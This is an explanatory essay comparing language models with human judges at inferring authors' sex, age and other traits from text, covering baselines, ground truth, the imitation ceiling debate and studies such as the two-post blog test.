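# Do language models already read people from text more accurately than people do?

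## What counts as beating human judges

Author profiling means inferring facts about a writer from the writing alone, including sex, age, schooling, personality, mood, honesty and sometimes identity. Computer scientists have built programs to do this for many years, most of them for just one or two attributes, such as sex and age. General-purpose language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt all of these guesses without special preparation, and researchers have begun to compare them with people on the same texts.

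*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) compares people with language models on pairs of blog posts, one written by a man and the other by a woman. The judge has to say which post the man wrote, and the correct answer comes from the bloggers' own statements of their sex. A higher score for the model could mean that it beat the average person or that it beat the best one, and the model might also score higher by recognising a blog it had already seen.

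### Language models

A language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is in a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, repeatedly adjusting it to make the actual next token slightly more probable. *Truesight*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why this training should teach a model about authors. A high-school student and an economist continue the same opening differently, so a model that can tell who is writing makes better predictions. "Truesight" is an informal name for the resulting ability to infer facts about an author that the text does not state.

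A model with only this training is a base model. It continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions, so a researcher who wants a guess writes a document whose natural continuation is the guess. The document may begin with many worked examples (many-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot). A chat model is a base model that developers have trained further to act as an assistant, using answers that people wrote and people's ratings of the model's own answers. According to Wen and colleagues, people supplied nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million preference judgments for Meta's Llama 2 chat models. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that learning from written answers is still imitation, but of a narrower group. Most of the paid writers are not experts, so the extra training could make the model lose some of the specialist knowledge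 it learned from ordinary text.

### Measures

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right, and it means little without a baseline. On the two-post task, random guessing gets about 50 of 100 pairs right, so 80 is far above chance. The baseline is higher when one answer is more common than the others. If 70 of 100 authors are men, someone who answers "man" every time scores 70%, so a judge who scores 72% has gained almost nothing from reading the text. Accuracy measured on a small test is also imprecise. A judge who gets 70 of 100 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 61% to 79%.

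For quantities such as age or extraversion, researchers often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the guesses rise and fall with the true values. Guesses of 30, 40 and 50 for people aged 20, 30 and 40 have a correlation of 1, although every guess is ten years too high. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between the guesses and the true values, is 100 here because it includes that ten-year error.

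For judges who give probabilities, a common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. A judge who says 80% scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25. When a text can have several correct labels at once, as with emotions, a common measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct labels that the judge names). If an author felt four emotions and the judge names two of them and nothing else, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

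### Four grades of "superhuman"

Suppose three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, guess the ages of four authors from their writing.

| Author | True age | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average of the three | Closest guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| 2 | 31 | 35 | 31 | 45 | 37 | 31 |
| 3 | 52 | 48 | 40 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| 4 | 19 | 23 | 29 | 29 | 27 | 23 |
| Mean squared error | | 16 | 77 | 75 | 38 | 5 |

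Cunningham defines four grades of superhuman performance. Each grade requires the model's mean squared error to be no larger than a human figure, which differs between grades. Below, *a* is the true answer, *hᵢ* is judge *i*'s answer, *m* is the number of judges, and *E* is the average over questions.

| Grade | Human error to match | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the judges' separate errors | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i E[(a-h_i)^2]$ | 56 |
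| Medium | the error of the judges' averaged answer | $E[(a-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i h_i)^2]$ | 38 |
| Strong | the error of the best single judge | $\min_i E[(a-h_i)^2]$ | 16 |
| Super-strong | the error of the closest answer anyone gives to each question | $E[\min_i (a-h_i)^2]$ | 5 |

In this example, a model with a mean squared error of 50 is superhuman only in the weak sense. A model with an error of 30 also beats the pooled guess but is still less accurate than Ana. At 10, it beats her too. To reach the super-strong grade, it would have to match an imaginary judge who knew which of the three judges to trust for each author.

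The rows have no fixed order of difficulty. Cunningham notes that the medium and strong grades cannot be ranked, since the best judge may do better or worse than the group's average guess. Ana beats the average in the example because the others mostly err in the same direction as she does, but by more. When errors cancel out, the average can beat the best judge. If the three judges guess 26, 28 and 36 for an author aged 30, their average is exactly right but none of their individual guesses is, so on that question the medium bar is higher than even the super-strong one.

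For either-or questions, a majority vote replaces the average, and the super-strong grade means little. Five judges who each get 60% of pairs right, independently of one another, reach 68% by majority vote. At least one of the five is right on 99% of the pairs, but if all five guessed by coin toss, at least one would still be right on 97%. The super-strong grade is informative only when there are many possible answers, as with an exact age or the author's name.

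Researchers who report a human baseline, meaning people's accuracy on the same task and text, do not always choose deliberately how strong to make it. Chess programs had to play Garry Kasparov, a strong baseline. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, reviewed tests of natural-language understanding and found much looser practice. In SuperGLUE, a well-known set of ten such tasks, most of the scores labelled human performance came from majority votes, which set a medium baseline, but for a task on word meanings the researchers averaged individual scores, which set a weak one.

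### What a guess is scored against

Ground truth is the answer against which researchers score a guess, and its origin decides whether a model could come out ahead at all.

The simplest kind of answer key is a recorded fact. The bloggers in the two-post task come from the Blog Authorship Corpus, which *PersonalBench* (2026) puts at 681,000 posts by 19,320 people, with demographic details attached. Some bloggers may have lied about their age, but no outside reader helped produce the answers, so a model can score higher than every human judge.

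Personality has no such record, so researchers use the writer's own answers to a personality questionnaire. Questionnaire scores are noisy, which limits how closely any judge's ratings can correlate with them, but the limit applies to both people and models, and either can still score higher than the other.

Other tests have an answer key that experts wrote or a panel agreed on. A test of emotional understanding, for example, may ask which of four replies would best calm an angry colleague, and the designers decide which reply is correct. A model can outscore people who had no part in writing the key, but not the people who wrote it. Cunningham gives the example of content moderation, where the truth is either the majority vote of paid raters or the considered view of a senior employee, and concludes that a computer could outperform people there only in the weaker senses.

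Finally, researchers may have only labels that annotators guessed from the text. No model can then beat the annotators, because their guesses count as the correct answers. Suppose annotators label 100 profiles and get 90 right. A model that labels all 100 correctly scores 90%, because it disagrees with the annotators on the ten they got wrong. To score 100%, it would have to reproduce all ten mistakes.

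*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of profiling by language models, scored models against labels made by people. The researchers collected the comments of 520 Reddit users and labelled the users' age, sex, income, location and four other attributes. They could see which forums the comments came from and could search the internet for difficult cases, while the models had only the comments. The top guess of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, matched 85.5% of the labels the researchers were reasonably sure of. Because the researchers' labels counted as the correct answers, that figure cannot show that a model is more accurate than people, and it probably understates GPT-4's accuracy. Two researchers both labelled about a quarter of the data, and they agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both were reasonably sure of. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222.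 The agreed cases may have been easier, but some of the "errors" in the main result were likely points on which two careful people would differ.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to supply their own social media posts and label the emotions each post expressed. Outside annotators and five language models then labelled the same 729 posts. Measured against the writers' own labels, the models reached an average F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for annotators of the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 for annotators from other groups. All of these scores are low. But if the researchers had treated the annotators' votes as the truth, as is common in the field, the models could not have outscored the annotators.

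*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), in a discussion of human labelling, reports that some researchers doubt that every item has one true label. This doubt is serious when the question is whether a post sounds bitter, but it hardly applies to how old the author was.

### What can pass for reading a person

Even with the author's own word as ground truth, a high score can come from something other than skill at reading people.

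Sometimes the text states the answer. In the Reddit data of Staab and colleagues, 311 of 1,184 labels were of the easiest kind, such as the education of a commenter who mentions having a master's degree. After the researchers used a commercial tool to blank out places, ages, dates, organisations and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy on the easiest labels fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. On the hardest, it fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%, a difference of one answer, since this test had just thirteen labels at that level.

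The topic can also give the answer away. Anybody can solve the two-post task if one post is about the writer's own pregnancy. In another example from Staab and colleagues, a commuter complains of getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. This is a real inference that could help somebody find the commuter, but it depends on knowing traffic rules and hardly at all on how the person writes. *Truesight* focuses on inference from style (word choice, syntax, errors, rhythm) and proposes a benchmark that would isolate it by masking names and paraphrasing texts. This restriction matters less when comparing models with people, because human judges see the same topics and plain statements. These cues therefore tend to raise everyone's score, and they favour the model mainly when the clue is obscure.

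Memorisation is more damaging, because it can let a model outscore people without inferring anything. The posts in the Blog Authorship Corpus date from 1999 to 2004, according to *PersonalBench*, and may well have been in a model's training data, perhaps alongside the bloggers' profiles. Staab and colleagues checked their data by giving models the opening of each of 720 longer comments and asking for the next fifty tokens. The only close matches were a few jokes, web addresses and other stock text. This is evidence against word-for-word recall in the models they could test, which did not include Anthropic's, but the check would miss a looser memory of an author. Testing on unpublished writing by newly recruited authors is a better safeguard.

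A comparison can also mislead if the human judges were unskilled or did not try. Declerck and colleagues found one reading test whose makers paid annotators $3.60 an hour, and another on which people had answered only 3% of the questions that the systems answered. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes crowd workers whose labels agreed with one another at close to the random rate, which is what careless clicking would produce. Sincere effort on a very hard task can produce the same result, so a low human score does not by itself show that the judges were at fault. To tell the two apart, readers need to know who the judges were. Declerck and colleagues want researchers to train and pay annotators properly and to publish each person's answers, so that readers can see the best and worst. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and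 biology, testers should report details that are relevant in other fields too: the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had.

A model can be faster and cheaper than human judges without being more accurate. Staab and colleagues needed 112 hours of human work to label their profiles, which they valued at about $2,250. GPT-4 went through the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, with eight requests running at once, making it roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. For privacy, this may be more important than accuracy, since a snoop with a million profiles could never have paid people to read them but could use a model, even one that guessed slightly worse.

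## Does learning from human text cap what a model can do?

People wrote nearly all the text that language models learn from, which is a theoretical reason to doubt that a model could read authors more accurately than people do. If this argument were sound, a model could at best match people, and any win over them would have to be due to careless judges, memorised text or a faulty answer key.

### The ceiling argument

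The strongest version of the argument starts from the fact that training rewards a base model for predicting what people actually wrote. If readers regularly write "about 30" for a certain kind of author who is really 40, a model that predicts those readers well will also answer 30, and training would penalise it for answering 40. On this view, a perfect imitation reproduces people's mistakes as well as their knowledge, and further training only makes the imitation more exact.

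Silver and Sutton (2025) make a careful case that learning from human text limits what a model can do, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They accept that imitation reproduces many human abilities to a competent level. But they think imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks", because new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside anything people have written down.

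They make a stronger claim about systems that learn from human ratings. If a rater scores an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, the system cannot discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. They write that the usual result is "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". They would replace the rater's opinion with signals from the world, such as exam results for a tutoring system. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Silver has since founded a company to pursue the idea. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, his investors Huang and Lin describe a planned system that uses no imitation.

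Silver and Sutton's examples of what a model cannot learn by imitation are discoveries that nobody has made yet. A blogger's age is different because, although the reader doesn't know it, the blogger does and may have written it down.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that he thinks text is too poor a source. According to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he says that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI because they have gigantic memory and retrieval but do not invent new solutions. He points out that a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch than the largest model has through text. Brown University (2026) reports that his alternative is a "world model" that learns from images, video, audio and other data to predict the results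 of an action.

LeCun's objection has less force for author profiling than for robotics, since human judges in these tests also get only the text. The judges do have a lifetime of meeting people, which no model has had, but models have read far more writing, by far more authors, than any person has. LeCun himself estimates that someone reading twelve hours a day would need about 400,000 years to get through a typical model's training text.

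According to an analysis in the *Journal of Creative Behavior*, reported by Futurism, language models can be at most as creative as an average person, because a system that works by probabilities eventually has to choose between ordinary outputs and nonsensical ones. Even if this is true of creative writing, the trade-off does not arise in guessing an author's sex, where the most probable answer is the one a good judge should give.

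### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, replies that predicting a text can demand more ability than writing it. For example, a person can write "2,021,027 is 1,009 times 2,003" by picking two prime numbers and multiplying them. A model that predicts the sentence from left to right has only the product and must find the factors, which is much more work. A computer can quickly multiply primes hundreds of digits long, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. On text like this, training continues to reward improvement long after the model matches the writer's ability.

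The same asymmetry appears in more ordinary text. A writer may spend an hour on a line that the model has to predict immediately. The internet also has records of things no person could do, such as games between chess engines, and a model would need to play like an engine to predict the moves.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning against superhuman AI. On its companion website, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes a hypothetical model trained only on texts written up to 1601. The model has to predict the positions of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded in his journal. Brahe never worked out the laws of planetary motion, which Johannes Kepler later derived from Brahe's data. But the model would predict the journal better if it grasped those laws, because they governed the positions Brahe recorded.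 Training would therefore favour an understanding that the writer of the text did not have.

Two other alignment researchers accept Yudkowsky's conclusion but dispute how much it shows. Jan Kulveit objects to comparing the difficulty of the model's task with that of being human. He argues that brains also predict things, such as signals from the eyes, and that doing so perfectly would require just as complete an understanding of the world. The two tasks can be compared only if we specify how well each is to be done, and neither people nor models are close to perfect.

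Paul Christiano illustrates the problem with a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move before playing. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard. A program that ignores the encrypted message and plays at random still wins a third of its games, so the difficulty of perfect play doesn't show how capable the program is.

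Christiano also asks where a model's ability comes from. It might work out what is true and use that to predict what a person will write, or it might reach good answers only by repeating useful steps of reasoning it copied from people. He suggests asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, and separately to predict how a person would reason about the story. If the imitated reasoning gives better forecasts, much of the model's ability depends on copying people. He expects each method to do better in some respects, since models have learned a good deal about news stories that people cannot put into words. Yudkowsky answered his critics that he had only meant to refute the claim that imitation gives a model no reason to become smarter than its sources, and all three reject that claim.

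What models actually learn is an empirical question. *If Anyone Builds It* conceded in early 2025 that language models were "not quite there yet", and cited studies in which models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A later note adds that AI systems have begun to do novel mathematical work. These systems have usually also been trained with reinforcement learning, so their successes do not show what imitation alone can achieve.

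The training task itself, predicting the next token of a text, is a cleaner test. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues ran two experiments comparing people and models on this task. One measured how often the first guess was right. The other measured perplexity, which is lower when a predictor gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. In both experiments people did consistently worse than even relatively small models such as GPT-3 Ada.

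The experiments show that a system trained to imitate human text can become better at predicting it than the people who write it. They do not show that the models inferred more about the writers than people did, because people seldom practise guessing tokens, and much of the skill concerns spelling, punctuation and stock phrases. PulseAugur's automated summary, *LLMs are poor models of human language due to being "too good"*, reports that a paper due in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* argues that language models predict too well to stand in for human readers, and that researchers should make them less capable for this purpose.

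### Noise and the majority vote

Cunningham identifies five mechanisms by which a model that only imitates people could give better answers than they do: noise, specialisation, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge. Noise is the easiest to understand, because taking a majority vote among people's answers removes much of it.

Suppose eleven people guess the sex of a blogger, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, which happens about 75% of the time:

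$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{11-k}\approx 0.75$$

With 101 such judges the figure is about 98%.

Now suppose that all eleven judges rely on one stereotype, for instance that women write about family and men about work, and that it gives the right answer for 60% of bloggers. Each judge is still right 60% of the time, but they are all wrong about the same bloggers, so the majority vote is also right 60% of the time. If each judge departs from the stereotype at random one time in ten, individual accuracy falls to 58%. Voting cancels out these random departures and brings the group's accuracy back to 60%, but no higher.

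A language model can take such a vote without anyone organising it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out the conditions mathematically. They imagine *k* experts who answer questions from the same pool and contribute equally to the training data. Expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability $f_i(y|x)$. A model that fits unlimited data perfectly learns the average of the experts:

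$$\bar f(y|x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

If the model then picks its answers at random according to these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. Zhang and colleagues have in effect proved the ceiling argument for this idealised case.

The proof fails if developers change how the model samples, which they can do with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned a probability of 60% for "man" and 40% for "woman" gives "man" six times in ten. Near 0, it gives "man" almost every time. Since the most probable answer is the one with the most support among the experts, a low temperature amounts to a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model with a low enough temperature beats every expert if and only if the most-supported answers score better than the best expert.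 They call this transcendence. It can happen even with a single expert who is right except for occasional random errors, or with several experts who are each reliable in one area and guess at random elsewhere, if the test covers at least two of those areas.

The researchers tested the theory on chess. The training data came from about a billion games played by people on Lichess in 2023, but each model was trained only on games by players below a certain rating. The models were given the moves as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three different strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached roughly 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on.

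Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some. This would make sense if weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and blunder in different ways. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed because better players make more similar moves, so a vote among them corrects less. They found that the variety of moves in common positions did fall as the rating limit rose. They also warn that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

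Whether voting helps with authors therefore depends on whether human readers make different errors. If one reader is misled by a joke and another by a spelling mistake, a model trained on their guesses could be more accurate than any of them. It could not if they all relied on the same stereotype, as people reading strangers often may.

### Specialisation and interpolation

People tend to write about what they know. Cunningham notes that a model predicting the likely answer to a question about fish will answer like someone who studies fish, and will switch to another kind of expert when the subject changes. This fails when the people who write the most about a subject are the least accurate, as with conspiracy theories.

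Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the chess work to cases where most people make the same mistake. They generated a large set of connected facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could already have been trained on them. They then created simulated experts, each right about some of the facts and wrong about the rest, and trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, on paragraphs by these experts.

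When the errors were random, a model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but close to 20% at a temperature of 1. When the experts wrote mostly about their own separate areas of knowledge, the model came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. This required many experts, and accuracy was higher when they kept more closely to their own subjects.

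For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that must hold if the model is to beat both. Let $r_a(x)$ be how well *a* answers question *x*, and $g(a|x)$ the share of the text about *x* that *a* wrote. Then

$$E\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big]>0$$

In words, whoever knows more about a question must on average also write more about it.

Interpolation goes further, because it can produce an answer that no single source has. In a simplified version of Cunningham's model, one reader has learned that bloggers on a certain site are 30 years old on average, and that those who sign with their full names average 42. Another reader knows the same overall average and that bloggers who use emoticons average 22. Neither has seen a post with both a full name and emoticons. A model trained on both readers' notes can start from 30, add 12 years for the full name and subtract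 8 for the emoticons, and estimate 34. The estimate will be right only if the two effects add up.

In practice, models combine facts from different experts less reliably than they pick the right expert. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required facts from two experts, such as where the composer of a certain anthem was born, when one expert knew the composer and another knew the birthplace. A newer model with a billion parameters answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. It reached 37% when the researchers varied the wording of the training text, and passed 60% when it first wrote out the intermediate fact, such as the composer's name.

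### Priors and tacit knowledge

A prior is what a learner assumes before seeing the evidence. People and neural networks start with different priors, so they can learn different patterns from the same data. Cunningham points to research going back to the 1950s in which simple linear formulas outperformed experts at clinical judgments based on a few cues. He knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people because of its different priors, but author profiling is much like the task in those older studies, since both involve combining several weak cues with sensible weights.

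The arithmetic uses likelihood ratios. If a certain turn of phrase is 1.5 times as common among men as among women, its likelihood ratio is 1.5. Suppose a post contains three such cues, with ratios of 1.5, 1.8 and 1.4, and that the cues are independent, so that among men, as among women, one cue makes another neither more nor less likely. A judge who starts at even odds multiplies:

$$1\times1.5\times1.8\times1.4=3.78,\qquad \frac{3.78}{1+3.78}\approx 0.79$$

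Together, the cues give a probability of about 79% that a man wrote the post. Any one alone would have given between 58% and 64%, which a reader could easily dismiss as worthless.

Independence matters as much here as it does in voting. If the cues with ratios of 1.8 and 1.4 always appear together because both come from writing about football, the second adds no information and the answer falls to 73%. To use weak cues well, a judge must notice them, know roughly how informative each one is and recognise when two of them carry the same information. People would find this hard with dozens of cues in one post. A model that has learned from millions of authors could do it in principle, though training may not give each cue the correct weight.

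Tacit knowledge is what people use but can't explain, such as a sense that a message "sounds like a teenager." Cunningham argues that a model can learn such judgments from examples and then use them in ways people cannot, especially to produce things. In one study he cites, people preferred summaries by a model trained on human ratings to human-written ones 70% of the time. He is cautious about this result because the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted. Learning tacit knowledge helps less with author profiling. A model that has learned a reader's sense of what sounds young could write convincingly as a teenager, but it would judge age from new messages about as well as that reader does.

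### Facts that authors disclose

Much of what a model could learn about authors comes from the authors themselves. Someone complains about a landlord for three paragraphs and then mentions being a 26-year-old nurse. Blogs have profile pages, articles end with a line about the writer, and people on forums give their age and sex when they ask for advice. The ceiling argument assumes instead that a model learns about authors from other people's opinions of them.

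When a model has to predict the "26" in the nurse's post, everything before it may help, including vocabulary, punctuation and the kind of complaint. Training scores the prediction against the age the nurse stated, not against a reader's guess. That age serves the same purpose as Brahe's record of Mars, except that the nurse already knows the answer and Brahe did not. The model can learn the connection between this kind of writing and the writer's age even if no reader has noticed it.

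The difference is clearest where people hold a false stereotype. Suppose men write 45% of the baking posts on some site, but readers attribute 90% of them to women. A model trained on the readers' guesses would learn to assign a 90% probability that a baking post's writer is a woman, while one trained on the writers' own statements of their gender would start from 55% and use better evidence from the rest of the post.

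Authors also meet the condition that Abreu and colleagues derived, since each is the leading expert on one subject, themselves. For example, if two bloggers each state their own age correctly 98% of the time and guess the other's correctly 60% of the time, each averages 79% over both questions. If 90% of the statements about each blogger's age come from that blogger, 94% of all the statements are correct, and a model that merely repeats them in proportion is more accurate than either blogger. If 90% come from the other blogger, only 64% are correct. People write about their own ages far more than strangers speculate about them, so the real situation is probably closer to the first case. For an author who isn't in its training data, the model still has to generalise from style to fact, but it can learn to do so from mostly accurate labels.

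Human readers rarely get comparable feedback. Someone who reads an anonymous post and pictures a middle-aged man will usually never find out whether they were right. Silver and Sutton distinguish an expert's opinion of a cake recipe, which is prejudgement, from a person's report of whether the cake tasted good, which counts as a signal from the world. By the same reasoning, an author's statement of age is a signal from the world, so the ceiling they attribute to human raters does not apply to a model that learns from it.

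This gives a rough prediction that models should pull ahead first on traits people routinely state in text, such as sex, age, occupation and home town. People also mention their moods fairly often, although they may not describe them accurately. Few publish their scores on a personality questionnaire, and hardly anybody who writes a false account says which parts are false. Where people rarely disclose such information, a model has to rely more on what others say about human nature, and the ceiling argument is somewhat stronger.

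### Where the argument keeps its force

A model may have learned more than people know and still answer as a person would. Cunningham imagines a model that has worked out the motion of Venus better than any astronomer in its training data, and compares two prompts. If the prompt asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model would naturally continue with the answer a person would give, including any error. If the prompt is an observation record that breaks off just before the position, the model would naturally continue with the true position. Asking who wrote a post is like the first prompt, because the text that usually follows such a question is a reader's guess. A document in which the author is about to state an age is like the second. The wording of a test can therefore hide a model's ability.

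Training a chat model may widen the gap. When raters cannot check who wrote a post, they can reward only guesses that seem reasonable to them, so they may rate a plausible wrong answer above a correct but surprising one. Silver and Sutton's argument about prejudgement applies most directly in this case.

Cunningham's model also shows how a system that imitates people can do worse than they do. If people write down only part of what they have observed, a learner with the same priors will do worse than them on everything else. Much of what people know about one another comes from tone of voice, faces and long acquaintance, and is never written down. Human judges can use that knowledge when they read a text, which may help them most with feelings and intentions.

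Different people can write the same words, so no reader, however it learned, can always tell from the text who the author is. If men send 70% of the messages that read exactly "Running late, start without me", the best possible judge answers "man" every time and is wrong 30% of the time. On very short texts, a careful person may already be close to the best possible accuracy, which leaves a model little room to do better. Longer texts leave more room because they contain more cues.

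## Tests against recorded facts: gender, age, education and income

### How well people guess

The more accurate people already are, the less room a model has to do better. Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, paid crowd workers in the United States to guess the gender of 2,607 Twitter users and the age of 826 others. The researchers checked these guesses against the gender users had given on another public profile or the year of birth they had given in a survey. Nine workers judged each user, each after reading twenty of the user's tweets. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in tasks where one of the tweets revealed the answer, and they banned the 28 people who got these wrong twice.

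The workers' individual guesses of gender were right 75.7% of the time, while always answering "woman" would have been right 52% of the time. The majority vote of the nine workers was right for 85.8% of users. If the workers had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have been right for about 96%, so readers apparently tend to be wrong about the same people. Most of the improvement came from the first three votes, and there was almost none after the fifth.

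*Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014) turned the same task into an online game. Thousands of players made about 42,000 guesses about 200 Dutch Twitter users, seeing 20 to 40 tweets each time. Players who made at least seven guesses averaged 71% on gender. The majority vote was right for 84% of the users. With about 210 guesses per user, it would almost never have been wrong if the players' errors had been independent. The answer key was slightly less direct than in the American experiment, because annotators had looked up each user's full profile and accounts on other sites. But the players saw only the tweets, so the key did not depend on guesses like theirs.

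The game showed players the right answer after every guess, feedback that readers of anonymous text usually lack. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign that players improved with practice. But the average session lasted fewer than three guesses and the longest only eighteen, so longer practice might still help.

People were worse at guessing age. In the American experiment, individual guesses were off by 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.6 for always guessing the sample's mean age. Averaging the nine guesses reduced the error to 6.1 years and raised the correlation with true age from 0.42 to 0.63. The Dutch players' guesses were off by 5.8 years individually and 4.8 when averaged, but 121 of the 200 users were under 20, which leaves less room for large errors. People underestimated older users' ages in both experiments, from the late twenties onward in the Dutch one. Nguyen and colleagues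 suggest that people between about 30 and 55 write in a more standard way because their workplaces expect it, which makes them hard to tell apart by age.

### Stereotypes that are true but overused

To find the words that misled people, Flekova and colleagues compared each topic's correlation with users' actual gender and its correlation with the workers' guesses. The stereotypes were mostly accurate. Men did tweet more about sport, politics and business, and women more about shopping, housework and feelings. But the workers relied on these stereotypes too heavily. For example, a group of words about public affairs, including "nation" and "rally", had a correlation of 0.28 with being a man and 0.37 with being guessed to be one.

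The errors on age followed the same pattern. Workers overestimated the age of people who tweeted about politics and underestimated the age of people who used slang. They also mistakenly took angry tweets as a sign of youth, though anger had no detectable relation to age in this sample.

Some authors would mislead almost any reader. In the Dutch game, 77% of 181 players thought a girl had written three tweets containing hearts and a winking face. The author was a 16-year-old boy who mostly talked to female friends on Twitter and may have picked up their style. Nguyen and colleagues argue that people use language to present a gender, which can differ from the sex on record, so such cases are not simply mistakes. For 21 of the 200 users, both their automatic system and most players were wrong. A better reader might find other cues in those tweets, but some of these users may be impossible for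 any reader to classify correctly.

### The two-post test

Wen and colleagues tested people on the two-post task by hiring five annotators through the freelancing site Upwork, all native speakers with extensive experience in reading and writing. The annotators read 100 pairs from the test set, and each pair received five answers. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The model was a 70-billion-parameter base model from Meta's Llama 3 series. It scored 80.5% when the prompt contained many other pairs with their correct answers, called golden labels. It scored 79.7% when the examples instead carried labels that the model had produced itself by a search procedure, without any correct answers from outside.

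The human figure is imprecise because it rests on only 100 pairs. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{100}}\approx 0.096$$

or about ten points either way, so people's true accuracy on such pairs could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. (Having five answers to each pair narrows the range somewhat, but not by much if the annotators make the same mistakes.) The same annotators also labelled 48 pairs from the training set and got 53.8% of those right. Over all 148 pairs they were right 58% of the time, with a margin of about eight points. Bad luck with the test pairs therefore cannot account for a gap of twenty points.

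In January 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published a re-run of the model's side of the test, with no new human judges. With golden labels, they got about 78% instead of 80%. The zero-shot score differed more, at about 75% instead of the roughly 65% that Wen and colleagues had reported. Shrivastava and colleagues are not sure why, but they found that the original prompts ended in a stray space. Llama models normally treat the space before a word as part of the word, so a prompt that already ends in a space makes the model more likely to continue with a number. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little. They could not reproduce the search procedure, but got equally good results from simpler methods.

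The higher zero-shot figure, 75%, gives a fairer comparison with the annotators. Wen and colleagues do not mention giving the annotators solved examples, so the model that scored 80% may have had help that the annotators did not. The model that scored 75% was given only the question and the two posts, as the annotators were. It still scored 15 points higher than they did, which is more than the margin of error.

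### How strong the human baseline was

The 60% appears to be an average of individual answers, not the score of a majority vote. No whole number of pairs out of 48 gives 53.8%, but 129 correct answers out of 240 (five for each pair) does. If the 60% is an average, the model beat the average annotator, which is superhuman performance in Cunningham's weak sense.

A majority vote of the five annotators would be harder to beat than the average annotator. The vote would be right 68% of the time if the annotators' errors were independent, but the Twitter experiments suggest that they are not. A model at 75% or 78% would probably beat such a vote, though 100 pairs are too few to be sure. Wen and colleagues did not publish individual scores, so the model may not have beaten the best annotator. One person could have scored 76% while the other four scored 56%, which also averages 60%.

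The human score is also surprisingly low beside the results from Twitter. Choosing between two posts should be easier than judging one, since the reader has only to decide which of them seems more likely to be a man's. To see how much easier, suppose that how masculine a text seems follows two bell curves of equal width, one for men and one for women. A judge who is right about single authors with probability $p$ should then be right about pairs with probability

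$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\right)$$

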